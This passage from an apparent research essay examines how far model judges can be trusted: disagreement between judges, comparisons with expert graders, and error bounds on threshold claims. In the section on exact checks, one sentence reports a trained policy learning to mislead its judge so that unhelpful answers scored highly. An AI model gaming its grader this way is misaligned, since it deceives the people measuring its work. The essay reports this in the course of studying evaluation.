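| Model that answered | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
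| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each come first with at least one judge. Qwen gives its own answers the joint highest score, but the other four judges all place Llama fourth and Qwen fifth. These scores are good evidence that the three newer models write better responses than the two older ones, but poor evidence about which of the three is best.

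The rankings were steadier on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support, where four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its specific rubrics reduce the influence of a judge's stylistic preferences. The models' scores were also further apart under most of the judges, which would also make the rankings steadier.

Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the responses. Differences in average leniency then cancel out, without requiring more verdicts than a single judge would. They compared rotation with using one randomly chosen judge, collecting five verdicts per question in both cases. On MT-Bench, using a single judge produced a different winner from the full panel in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotation. The full panel's result may itself be wrong, though, and neither method can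 remove an error that all five judges share.

Model judges can disagree even when they have a reference answer. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of about 800 hard science problems, has long and complex answers that can't be compared using rules. When Qwen3-235B replaced GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, o3's score fell by 5.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.6 and Grok-4's by 2.2. Some of the new rejections were clearly wrong. One question asked for the average number of comparisons a sorting algorithm makes, and the reference answer was $2n\log n$. The Qwen judge read the logarithm as base 2 and rejected o3's correct answer of $2n\ln n$.

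By these figures, o3 dropped from first to third among the four models that both judges graded. However, the main results in *ATLAS* list a lower score for o3 with the original judge, which already puts it third, so the ranking may not have changed.

Changing the judge can alter a ranking if it shifts two models' scores by different amounts. On *ATLAS*, the shifts for o3 and Grok-4 differed by 3.1 points, so a two-point lead between them could have come from the judge. On *JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from Japanese financial exams, replacing the judge with Claude Opus 5.5 moved each model's overall score by at most 1.7 points and left the order unchanged. A judge grades only part of that benchmark, so it has less influence on the total.

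Comparing scores from different judges is riskier still. *MeditronFO* graded gpt-oss-120B with Gemma 4 31B in place of GPT-4.1, and the model's score on HealthBench's general criteria was 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published. The model also wrote new answers under a length limit, so the judge may not be responsible for the whole difference. Either way, the difference does not measure progress. *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

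### Experts and judges on whole pieces of work

Most tests of judges use short responses, but *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers to realistic business problems, such as a restructuring that requires talks with a German works council. Forty-seven experts spent more than 4,000 hours writing 413 tasks and grading the answers of six models. Two experts graded each answer. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning, and compared it with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the same answers in the same way.

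| Model | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge | Average mark, experts | Average mark, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.1% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 47.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 39.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 34.5% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

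The judge and the experts ranked the models identically, but the gap between the best and worst models on the checklist was 33.8 points for the judge and 24.1 for the experts. If the experts were always right, a judge with the same error rates for all six models would have multiplied the gap by J, which could only have narrowed it. The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between models. Its score was 0.9 points below the experts' for Fable 5 and 10.6 points below for Mistral Large.

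Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge exaggerates differences and misses the subtlety of human judgment. Another possible explanation is that the experts' own errors narrowed the gap between good and bad answers. Two experts who graded the same answer often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.52 for their checklist results and 0.29 for the average marks. If experts sometimes tick requirements by mistake and overlook others, good and bad answers will look more alike than they are.

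The judge's rankings were closer to an individual expert's than two experts' rankings were to each other. Arnal and colleagues think this is because the judge's scores are more spread out. To find out which grades are correct, several experts could discuss each disputed requirement and agree on a verdict, and researchers could then compare the judge's grades with those verdicts.

A judge can also be too generous with work of this kind. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared automatic and human scores on open-ended business questions. The judge's scores were 6.4 points higher on average, and only 40% of them were within 10 points of the human score. On *EuroExec*'s checklists, the judge was stricter than the experts for every model, so a fixed adjustment that corrected scores on one benchmark would make scores on the other less accurate.

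The people best placed to judge a research result may be those who already know the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A score for the engineering alone would have suggested much more success. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, and the original authors may have had firm ideas about what a good answer should look like.

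### Claims that a model has reached a fixed level

Ranking two models only requires the judge to treat them alike. A claim that a model has reached a fixed level also requires that the score be roughly accurate and that the level mean what people think it means.

On GDPval, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as better than or as good as the human professional's. A score of 50% on this measure would not necessarily mean parity with human experts, because it counts ties as successes. A model with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses would score 50%, even though the experts preferred the human's work more often.

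Random disagreement between experts has little effect on this particular claim. Leaving ties aside, suppose that each expert independently picks the wrong deliverable with probability $e$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

which equals the observed 70.8% when $e$ is about 18%. A reported win rate of 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of 46.3%. A shared preference could matter more. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, so Claude's distance from parity depends on how much weight experts give to appearance. Experts may also have recognised some models by their writing style.

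*EuroExec* suggests a much larger gap between models and experts. Arnal and colleagues count a task as solved if the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist and its average mark is at least 3. By that standard, Fable 5 solved 56.9% of all tasks, and human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33. The comparison favors the humans, because they had written the questions and checklists themselves and knew what the graders would look for. Writers also had to revise each task until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of its checklist on average, as graded by another model. The blind rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on the checklist. In those, experts ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

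Small grading errors can also change how many tasks a model is counted as solving, because it must meet 60% of a task's checklist to pass. Fable 5 met 61.9% on average, so a slightly stricter grader could turn many of its passes into failures. The judge's grades for GPT-5.5 were 7.3 points lower than the experts', which could change its share of solved tasks considerably without changing its rank.

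A developer may also use a threshold to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Underrating is then the more serious error. Suppose that safeguards are required above a true accuracy of 55%, and that a judge reports 53%. If the judge's sensitivity is somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95, and its false positive rate between 0 and 0.10, the formula gives a lowest and a highest possible accuracy:

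$$\frac{0.53-0.10}{0.95-0.10} = 51\% \qquad \frac{0.53-0}{0.80-0} = 66\%$$

The threshold lies inside this range, so the score cannot show that the model is below it. The developer would have to measure the judge's error rates more precisely, have people grade the answers, or apply the safeguards anyway. With a reported score of 20%, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to 25%, and judge error would no longer be a reason to doubt that the model is below the threshold. The test might still miss a dangerous ability for other reasons, such as a poor choice of tasks.

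### Whether AI advances faster where exact checks exist

AI has made very fast progress in mathematics and programming, where programs can check much of the work. One explanation is that exact checks make better rewards. Programs can grade far more attempts than people could, so a model gets more practice. Exact checks are also harder to exploit than model judges. In one case, a policy trained for long enough against a judge learned to mislead it, and its unhelpful responses scored near the top of a writing benchmark. If this explanation is right, AI really does improve faster at tasks with exact checks.

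The rival explanation is that progress elsewhere is just as fast, but judged scores understate it. If a judge has a constant J of 0.5, the measured gain is only half the true gain.

How much of a true gain appears in judged scores depends heavily on the judge's J, which is difficult to estimate when experts disagree. HealthBench's figures allow rough estimates. Suppose that responses meet half of the criteria and that all errors are evenly split, so that macro-F1 equals the rate of agreement. If the physicians' grades are always right, GPT-4.1's 70.7% agreement with them gives it a J of 0.41. But physicians agree with one another only 67.2% of the time, as they would if each were wrong about 21% of the time, independently of the others. GPT-4.1 would then have to be right about 85% of the time to reach 70.7% agreement, and its J would be 0.71. A true gain of 10 points would appear as about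 4 points in the first case and 7 in the second.

Model judges could hide a good deal of progress, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *EuroExec* suggests the opposite, since its judge rated models further apart than the experts did. But it compared different developers' models at one time, and a judge might behave differently with successive versions of one model. Judges can also exaggerate progress if newer models write in a style that judges score more highly. Exact checks have a similar problem with code, since maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

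The first explanation also has a weakness, because a program does not always give more accurate rewards than a judge. When the correct answers were equations and sets, training with a strong judge that had a reference answer worked far better than training with a rule. In the access-rule experiment, rewards from a judge with a narrow task worked about as well as the exact score. A reward's accuracy and resistance to exploitation may matter more than whether it comes from a program.

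Three kinds of experiment could help to separate the explanations:

1. Take answers from several generations of models to questions with a reliable key, and have a judge grade them without seeing the key. If the judge reports much slower progress than the key does, it is hiding some of the improvement.
2. Have experts grade old and new models' open-ended work together, without knowing which is which, and compare the gains they see with the judge's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when experts graded GDPval. Progress can evidently be substantial on work without an answer key, though it may owe something to training on maths and code.
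3. Repeat the access-rule experiment's comparison of an exact score and a judge as rewards on a wider range of tasks, again with an exact check to test the trained models.

Comparing the growth of scores on existing benchmarks is a poor substitute. A ten-point gain on a maths competition and a ten-point gain on a set of business problems are different amounts of progress, and benchmark designers often choose questions that current models fail. HLE is hard to place in the comparison because a model judge grades it, but every question has an answer key. Its steep rise shows that a judged score can increase very quickly when the judge's task is easy, but it is weak evidence of progress on work that has no key.
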